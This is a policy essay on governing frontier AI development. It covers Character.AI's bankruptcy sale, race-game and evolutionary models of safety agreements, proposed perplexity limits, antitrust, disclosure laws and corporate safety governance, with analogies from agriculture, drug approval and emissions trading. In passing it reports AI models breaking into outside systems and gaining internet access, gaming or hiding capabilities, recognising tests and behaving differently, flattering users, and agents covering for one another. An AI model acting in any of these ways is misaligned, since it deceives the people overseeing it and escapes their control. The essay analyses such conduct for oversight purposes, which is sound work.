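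Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims from before the sale would then have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the new owner. The two bids total about $52 million, and the company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone who won a large judgment might therefore recover little of it from Character.AI. One way around this is to sue Google as well, as Garcia did, because Google can pay.

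If the sale goes through, the market will have eliminated a firm but kept the variant that people use. The new owner might run the app more cheaply, since it would not inherit all the old debts. It would still be liable for any harm the app causes after the sale, which gives it a reason to be careful, unless it is also judgment-proof because it owns little besides the app.

State attorneys general have tried to make the sale of Character.AI depend on safety. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they told the court in October that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. They later set nine conditions, and the company's standard sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The judge could still write such conditions into the order approving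 the sale, and the buyer would have to accept them to take over the app.

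## Agreements to hold back and duties on those who run AI companies

Liability affects each developer separately, so it does little for one that would like to slow down but expects a faster rival to take its customers. An agreement might get both to slow down.

### Why a promise is not enough

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or to hold back, which means delaying risky work until they have tested it. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

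| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing instead of 6, and if B races, A gets 3 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A and B promise each other to hold back, the payoffs stay the same, and each can still gain 3 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

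A penalty for cheating changes the payoffs. The agreement then holds only if

chance of detection × penalty > 3

A penalty of 10 is enough if inspectors catch cheats 40% of the time, but not if they catch them 25% of the time.

Developers who face each other repeatedly can keep an agreement to hold back without a formal penalty. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and from then on always races. A developer that cheats gets 3 more in the present round but 3 instead of 6 in every later one. If d is the weight a developer gives to each round relative to the one before, those later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d) today. They are at least as large as the gain, and the agreement holds, if d is at least one half.

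That assumes each developer always notices when the other cheats. If it notices with probability q in each round, the condition becomes

d ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

If cheating has a 25% chance of being detected, a developer will keep the agreement only if it values the next round at least 80% as much as the present one. If cheating can't be detected, no amount of patience is enough, so verification matters more than the promise. Frequent checks also help, because a cheat gains less before being caught. A developer that values next year at 40% of this year would break an agreement with annual inspections, even if they always caught cheats. But it would keep the agreement if the inspections were quarterly, because it values the next quarter at about 80% of the present one.

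Developers may discount the future out of impatience, or because they expect the competition to end soon. If a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the winner of this round will dominate the industry permanently, later rounds count for at most 40% as much, which is too little for the threat of retaliation to deter it. This may be the hardest problem for AI agreements, because a company that expects to build a decisive system soon has little to fear from what its rivals do afterwards. False alarms can also end an agreement. If inspectors wrongly accuse somebody in 5% of rounds, the agreement lasts about 20 rounds on average, and then both sides race forever.

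Agreements work mainly through incentives, but a one-sided agreement also has a selection effect. A developer that holds back while its rival races earns a ninth as much, so the rival can buy more chips and hire more people. Over time the developers that keep their promises become the smallest. Like Bostrom's tax, an agreement therefore has to cover every serious competitor.

### Evolutionary models of an AI race

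The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors have studied more elaborate versions of this game. In *To regulate or not* (2019), they assume that developers need a number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field of AI. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if developers finish together. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe ones save that money and move s times as fast, but they risk a disaster that would make them lose their winnings.

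The developers in these models imitate each other rather than work out their best strategy. Now and then, one compares its earnings with another's and, if the other earns more, probably copies it. Han and colleagues thus use the mathematics of selection to study incentives. A fine or reward changes what each practice earns, and imitation spreads the practice that earns more. The results show where a policy might lead an industry, but not how much of the change would come from deliberate choice.

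When the prize is much larger than the cost of precautions, two thresholds determine the outcome. Let r be the chance that an unsafe developer suffers a disaster. Developers as a group do better if all of them are safe when

r > 1 − 1/s

but safe conduct prevails without intervention only when

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, the risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to the developers. Above 78%, skipping precautions is so dangerous that the practice dies out as developers imitate more successful ones. Between the two, developers skip precautions even though they would all be better off if nobody did. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later review of the work, concludes that regulation is needed in this range.

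Developers that calculate their best option would behave differently in part of that range. With the same payoffs, a developer that trusts its rival to be safe does best by being safe too once the risk passes 1 − 1/(2s), or about 67%. Between 67% and 78%, these developers therefore need only assurance that the other will be safe, and a credible promise might be enough. Developers that copy successful ones would still tend toward racing.

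*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, 2020) compares punishments that slow unsafe developers with rewards that speed up safe ones. Punishment can help when risk is in the middle range, if it slows unsafe developers enough. At lower risks, it can force developers to take precautions that aren't worthwhile, which Han calls over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem and, in several scenarios, make development both safe and faster. People who want AI development to slow down may not see the extra speed as an advantage.

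Voluntary commitments offer another way to avoid over-regulation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares penalising all unsafe conduct with penalising only developers that break a promise to be safe. Both policies reduce unsafe conduct in the middle range of risk. Penalising only broken promises also avoids the over-regulation that the broader penalty causes at lower risks, because developers can decline to promise.

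This conclusion depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the baseline model, only the unsafe developer does. At a 20% risk, a group of unsafe developers who all work 50% faster earns 20% more than a safe group, so a safety rule counts as over-regulation in the model. But if each disaster also did outsiders harm worth more than two-thirds of the prize, society would be better off with the rule. For AI systems that could harm millions of people, the range of risks that calls for regulation is probably much wider than the model implies, and letting developers opt out is much harder to defend.

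The basic model also lets any developer compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places developers in networks where some have many more connections than others. It suggests that a regulator could influence a whole industry by acting on a well-connected minority. That is encouraging for frontier AI, where developers mostly imitate a few companies. Still, nobody has estimated the models' speeds and risks using data from real companies, so the models are better for showing which quantities matter than for recommending a particular fine.

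### A limit that developers could share

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree to limit how far superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people) may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI, but within limits. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

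OpenAI's reasoning resembles the race game. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious developers need shared rules to avoid falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, a developer that races while the others hold back still gets the game's payoff of 9.

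The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Verification generally has this drawback, because whatever lets a rival check a promise may also help it compete.

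Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published its loss figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss alone would work poorly. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), one objection was that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Loss also doesn't reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning, so Kaplan would add measures of their abilities after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

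*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example of gaming. A very capable model might never use the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing one, because it would give that text zero probability. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or retraining the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Inspectors would therefore still need a good deal of access, even with a precise measure.

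Even if companies honestly followed a limit on perplexity, their models could still improve. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since developers would put more effort into other kinds of training under the limit.

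Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit is in place, developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them fully, so a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could catch up very quickly. In the race game, this raises the payoff from cheating. If a lone racer's payoff grows from 9 to 12, the expected penalty must exceed 6 instead of 3, and with perfect detection the next round must count for two-thirds as much as the present one instead of half. An agreement that developers keep easily in its first year could therefore fail in its third, even if the developers themselves have not changed.

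They still support the limit if a reasonable outside body judges compliance, because a delay gives people more time to prepare and developers could improve the standard over time. That seems right for a first agreement, which would be dangerous only if governments mistook it for a complete one.

### Small steps and broad principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. As a unilateral first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

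The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself. Over those six generations, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

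Häggström is right that 84 days is very little. The wait could still be a useful first step, since a developer that holds back slightly loses little if its rivals don't respond. Embedded evaluators could confirm that Anthropic was keeping its commitment, which would make it easier for a rival to match the wait or agree to a longer one.

Amodei also relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This combines both routes, because employees move to the more careful company and its rivals change their conduct to attract them. The account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, who gives no figures on how often rivals adopted the practice.

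Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed that companies training frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing whatever the auditor finds. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the industry policing itself, though Amodei called it only "a start".

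The outside auditor could make cheating easier to detect. But the audit results go to the company's board, so rivals may not learn about a breach, in which case they cannot respond to it. The accord also does not limit how capable models may become. The companies that sign may be those that already planned to do what it requires, a problem the monetary treaty also had.

Governments may get further. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He was responding partly to a warning from the AI Security Institute that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026)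 reproduces the warning.

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting makes sense if a British law would mainly drive work abroad, but British developers will face no new duties in the meantime. Incident reports and independent checks would help countries verify compliance with a later limit on capability, which might be the compact's most useful contribution even if it set no limit itself.

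### When holding back looks like a cartel

An agreement among American companies to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products may look like one. Monitoring and penalties would help a safety agreement hold, but they would also make a court suspicious, because cartels use them to detect and punish members who cheat. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected the public from dangerous work.

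On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law allows competitors to reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers have to show more than similar statements. This may be why Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, has each developer adopt the common limits individually. That arrangement carries less legal risk, but it is weaker in the race game because no developer has promised anything to the others.

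Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to compare test methods and share accident reports. A pact not to train models beyond some limit would restrict competition much more directly, and companies would probably want firmer protection before signing it. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid this antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not an agreement with rivals.

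The companies also face a lawsuit for not slowing down. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings can therefore serve as evidence in both lawsuits, which might lead executives to say less about the danger.

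If the nonprofits won, the court's order would restrain five companies at once, so none of them would have to trust the others to hold back. But developers not bound by the order would gain from the pause.

### What developers must disclose

Some laws already place duties on frontier developers. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models.

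| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main disclosures** | A public safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Public safety protocols, and incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data and, for models with systemic risk, serious incidents |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
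| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks, and makes large developers run an anonymous reporting channel | Has no special protection, so general state labour law applies | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

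SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and handle risks from using models internally. The law lets developers choose their own methods, but they must follow the framework they publish, and the state attorney general can enforce it. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. A developer may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

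The American fines are small compared with the cost of delay. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic would lose $156 million in sales for each week of delay. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about an hour's delay and a $3 million fine about three hours'. The largest European fine would be about $2.4 billion, or more than 15 weeks' delay. A developer that compared only these sums would take the European rules far more seriously. But a company could be fined separately for each of several violations, and it might fear bad publicity more than the fine.

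Disclosure can also have a selection effect. Once safety reports are public, customers can choose more careful developers, and insurers can charge careless ones higher premiums. Incident reports are less useful for this because California keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. For the same reason, they would not help one developer check whether another was keeping an agreement.

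None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The Senate draft would let the federal government block dangerous models, but it would also override state AI laws. Passed whole, it would replace weak disclosure duties with a much stronger control on releases. American developers would have fewer duties than they have now if Congress kept only the override.

### Who gets to decide

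Rules inside a company can be stricter than the law, but the people bound by them may be able to change them. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since required safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before public release.

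These reviews show that a company can stop itself, at least for a few days. They can block a release, but the company that profits from the release also runs them. Basu cites an earlier New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, OpenAI's directors have a legal duty that most directors lack: when they decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain, an open letter about the company's restructuring, stresses that OpenAI's founding articles commit it to benefiting all of humanity, and that even building advanced AI must come second to that purpose. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, its nonprofit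 kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. A safety committee can also halt a release. An attorney general can act if the directors ignore the terms, but would first have to learn what they discussed and then show that they weighed profit where they should not have.

Anthropic's arrangements concern who chooses directors more than what directors must decide. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the structure in the company's filing to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, which ends only after the number of founders in the holding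 company has stayed below three for 90 days.

This is closer to selection than to incentives. If the board gives up revenue for safety, public shareholders can't replace it for doing so, so directors willing to make that choice can stay. The structure protects careless directors equally well, as long as the trustees approve of them. Anthropic also still needs customers and money for chips, and employees who own shares still gain when the price rises. It chose a 14-day wait although its chief executive recommends at least 60, which suggests that competition still influences its decisions even when shareholders' votes don't. The trust's powers have no end date, but an amendment can change them.

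A duty to put safety first may therefore change little if the people who hold it already agree with it, or if nobody can check how they decide. Its effect also depends heavily on the staff who inform the board, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether those staff can speak freely.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that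 the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI says it enforced a confidentiality rule that any developer needs, especially one that shares unreleased models with outsiders, while the researchers say it removed people for doing work that its safety commitments depend on. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right. Either way, the dismissals changed who does safety work at OpenAI and may have changed what the remaining staff are willing to say. The second change could be larger, because only three people left and all the remaining staff heard about it.

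California's whistleblower protection might not cover a similar dispute. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but METR is a private organisation. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports made to approved outside evaluators, with rules about which secrets staff may share. An embedded evaluator would also help, because staff would be talking to someone the company had already agreed to admit.

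A board could investigate whether dismissals had silenced its staff by having an outside auditor count the safety concerns raised before and after the dismissals and track what happened to the people who raised them. If those people left at a higher rate than their colleagues, the company would be selecting for staff who stay quiet. If they stayed but raised fewer concerns, their incentives might have changed, but the auditor would also have to check whether there was less to report.

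## How each toolkit has performed outside AI

Most of these instruments are too new in AI to have a track record, but governments have used similar ones for decades on farms, power stations, drug companies and weapons laboratories. Researchers have evaluated some of those policies carefully. A precedent is a guide to AI only if the conditions that made it succeed or fail also exist in AI.

### Refuges for insects

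Selection is easiest to see in living things that cannot know a policy exists, such as insects. Since 1996 farmers have grown crops with genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which make the plants produce proteins that kill certain insects. Bt cotton kills almost all caterpillars of the pink bollworm, a serious pest, and the few resistant survivors produce the next generation. The main defence against resistance is a refuge, a plot of ordinary cotton where susceptible insects survive. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* explains that refuges are especially effective when resistance is rare and recessive, meaning that an insect must inherit it from both parents. Most resistant survivors then mate with insects from the refuge, and their offspring die on Bt cotton.

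Let q be the share of gene copies that give resistance, and R the share of the crop that is refuge. If the insects mix freely and only fully resistant ones survive on Bt plants, then while resistance is rare

proportional growth of q per generation ≈ q × (1 − R) / R

Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 gives resistance. With a 25% refuge, that share, q, grows by 0.3% in the first generation and takes about 340 generations to reach a half. With a 1% refuge, it grows by 10% at first, then faster, and reaches a half in 15 generations.

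Arizona and India come close to the two cases. From 1996 to 2005, most Arizona growers planted the required refuges, and ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the crop every year. The pink bollworm stayed susceptible, and a campaign that also released sterile moths later eradicated it from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. India required refuges of at least 20%, but farmers largely did not plant them. Bollworms collected there in 2008, six years after legal planting began, already resisted the first Bt protein, and by 2015 resistance to cotton with two proteins was widespread. In *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023) found that resistance had a similar genetic basis in strains from different countries, so they attribute the different outcomes to management. The countries differ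 in other ways, but this is good evidence that refuges delay resistance if farmers plant them.

China had no refuge rule, and resistance there began to rise. Then farmers switched to second-generation hybrid seed, which produces about one ordinary plant in four, and the insects became susceptible again. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, say that farmers did this "voluntarily and unknowingly", apparently because the seed offered short-term benefits. The farmers' incentives happened to favour a change that improved the insects' selection environment.

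American corn growers had the opposite incentives. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers' profits* (2025) describes an analysis of 12 years of data from ten states. Rootworms did much less damage in the eastern states than in the western ones, yet farmers in both planted rootworm-resistant corn at similar rates, partly because seed companies bundle that trait with others. Each planting makes the trait less effective for all farmers, but individual farmers have little reason to consider this. Many planted more than was profitable even for themselves. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* puts the total loss to farmers at about $1.6 billion.

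Seed companies have responded to resistance by putting several insect-killing traits into one plant. If two traits each kill 99% of insects independently, one insect in 10,000 survives both, but if the insects already resist one trait, one in 100 survives. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) found in 12 field studies that resistance to older Bt proteins left corn that combined them with a newer trait less protected. An AI developer that adds a safeguard to one that models can already evade may likewise get less protection than it expects.

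AI developers face a problem like the corn growers'. A safety test loses some of its value whenever a developer trains a model to pass it, yet each developer gains by training on tests that everyone needs. The refuge has no counterpart in AI, because it relies on resistant and susceptible insects mating. But a regulator could keep some tests secret and use them sparingly, which would not require developers' cooperation the way refuges require farmers'.

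### Antibiotics on Danish farms

For decades farmers gave healthy animals antibiotics in their feed to make them grow faster. One of these drugs, avoparcin, is related to vancomycin, which in 1995 was among the last drugs that worked against some multidrug-resistant hospital infections. Denmark banned avoparcin that year and had banned all antibiotic growth promoters by 2000.

Avoparcin resistance in a common gut bacterium of chickens quickly fell from nearly 73% to just over 5%, according to The Pig Site's *Farm antibiotics and bacterial resistance rates in food animals*. Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007) report in *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* that fewer than 3% of these bacteria resisted vancomycin by 2005.

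In pigs, resistance hardly changed for several years. Nearly all the resistant bacteria belonged to one strain, which carried resistance to vancomycin and to another family of drugs, the macrolides, on the same piece of DNA. Farmers were still feeding pigs a macrolide called tylosin, which helped this strain survive. Vancomycin resistance declined only after farmers cut their use of tylosin in 1998.

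Antibiotic use in Danish food animals fell by 54% between 1994 and 2001, according to WHO (2003). Some of the reduction did not last. *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production* reports that use for treating sick animals roughly doubled between 1996 and 2003, largely in young pigs, while WHO found that such use in 2000 and 2001 was similar to 1994. Both can be right, because in 1995 Denmark limited vets' profits from selling antibiotics, which may have made use in 1996 unusually low. In 2024 farmers used 87 tonnes, slightly less than in 2001. DTU's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) reports that resistance in pigs continued to rise, though resistance to the drugs most important for people remained very low or absent in the bacteria under general surveillance.

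Bacteria cannot respond to incentives, so Denmark changed which ones spread by changing what farmers and vets could do or earn. Chicken producers gave up antibiotic growth promoters voluntarily before the final ban. The policy worked because resistance lost its advantage when the drug disappeared, and because Denmark measured both drug use and resistance. An AI regulator could copy the measurement, but finding what rewards a fault may be harder. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to its use of user ratings in training, but the Danish pig case shows that a second reward can sustain a fault after the first is gone.

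### Hens bred by the cage

The animal geneticist William Muir changed the fitness criterion itself. Hens in shared cages may peck one another to death, so a breeder who keeps the best individual layers may be keeping the bullies. In a cage of nine,

effect on the cage = effect on own eggs + 8 × effect on each cagemate's eggs

In a cage of nine hens, one that lays 10 more eggs than average but reduces each cagemate's output by 2 lowers the cage's total by 6. Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected whole families based on their cage's performance. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same rate as among unselected hens in single-bird cages.

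This method works much better when group members are related. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, the birds' weight rose by 1.3 grams per round of selection when breeders housed relatives together, but by only 0.13 grams with random groups, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment in which breeders ignored the birds' effects on each other. The birds grew no heavier and more of them died.

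Copies of an AI model resemble each other more closely than sister hens do, so a developer could use Muir's method almost directly, by running copies together and keeping the version whose groups do best. The score would have to include effects on people, or the developer might select for agents that cover up one another's mistakes. The method is harder to apply across companies, because nobody can reject a whole group of agents that come from five rival developers.

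### Approval before sale

Since 1938, the United States has required evidence that new drugs are safe, and since 1962, proof that they work. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. But Kelsey was using the 1938 law, so her success provides little evidence about what the 1962 law added.

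In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the cost of the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Peltzman concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on every prescription. The law may not account for the whole decline, since drug research also became less productive in Britain in the 1960s.

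Even an approval requirement that works will reduce the number of new drugs, so its value depends heavily on how many of the missing drugs were worthless. Peltzman tried to infer this from the market, but doctors and patients may misjudge a drug that nobody has tested properly. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that cheap, poor trials would outcompete careful ones if no regulator set a standard. If so, an unregulated market is a poor guide to how well a drug works. The FDA's review of about 3,400 products already on sale before 1962 gives this some support, since it found just over 1,000 of them ineffective.

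Delay also does harm. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a six-month delay in approving covid vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, including the harm from people turning to remedies outside the FDA's control. Slow approval of AI models could similarly send users to open-weight models that no regulator has checked.

Drug approval both shapes what spreads and changes developers' incentives. The FDA keeps some drugs off the market, and companies that expect this drop weak candidates and run better trials. Both effects depend on trials that predict what a drug will do in ordinary use. An AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

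### Technology withheld from the Soviet bloc

From 1949 until 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on technologies that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. The controls were only as effective as enforcement in the least careful member country. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied machine tools and controllers that the Soviet Union could use to make quieter submarine propellers. Breaking the rules was more profitable because other suppliers were obeying them.

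A panel of the US National Academies estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones but central planning would have held them back anyway. AI chips have fewer suppliers than machine tools did, which makes their export easier to control, but chip controls cannot stop better training methods from spreading.

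### A market in sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress set a limit on power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The government gave each plant allowances to emit a certain number of tons, and the plant's owner could use, save or sell these allowances. Instruments measured each plant's emissions continuously, and the fine was $2,000 for every ton emitted without an allowance. Emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, although electricity generation from coal rose 25%. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that compliance was nearly 100% and that the programme cost at least 15% less than conventional rules would have.

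Some of the success was luck. Railway deregulation had already made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, so emissions would probably have fallen somewhat even without the market. The benefits were worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of at most $2 billion. But more than 95% of the benefits came from reducing fine particles that damage people's health, which was not the law's main purpose.

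Under allowance trading, a ton of sulphur dioxide cost the same wherever a plant emitted it, although a ton emitted upwind of a city does more harm than one emitted in a desert. Chan, Chupp and colleagues calculated in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that trading raised health damage by $2.1 billion in 2002, because western plants had sold allowances to eastern plants near more people. A uniform charge on AI computing power could go wrong in the same way, because an operation used for a translation model would cost as much as one used for a model that can attack power grids.

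Court decisions and later rules eventually made the market almost worthless. Emissions kept falling for years, but in 2025 they rose by 18% at coal-fired plants (Reilly, 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). Coal generation grew by 13% that year, partly to supply new data centres. The 2025 total was still less than a twentieth of power stations' 1990 emissions. An incentive's effects can therefore outlast it if companies have bought equipment or closed plants in response. A developer that has built a good testing system might also keep using it after a fine was abolished, though it could reassign its testing staff more easily than a power station could remove a scrubber.

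The market's main advantage was that instruments in each chimney could measure the harmful substance directly, whereas regulators have no instrument that measures the harm an AI model does.

### Who pays when an old aircraft crashes

Before 1994, Americans could sue the maker of a small aircraft over a crash even if the aircraft was decades old. Congress then barred most such claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examined how owners and pilots behaved when they could no longer expect compensation. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

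The age limit makes the finding convincing. A manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft when it turns 18, so the response had to come from owners and pilots. In a working paper with the same title, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) found a fall of about 11% when the law took effect, and a similar one when younger aircraft turned 18 in later years. They found no fall when they repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987. Pilots also flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

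Their model explains why liability involves a trade-off. If the manufacturer pays a share s of the loss from an accident, then

value of a precaution to the owner = (1 − s) × fall in risk × loss

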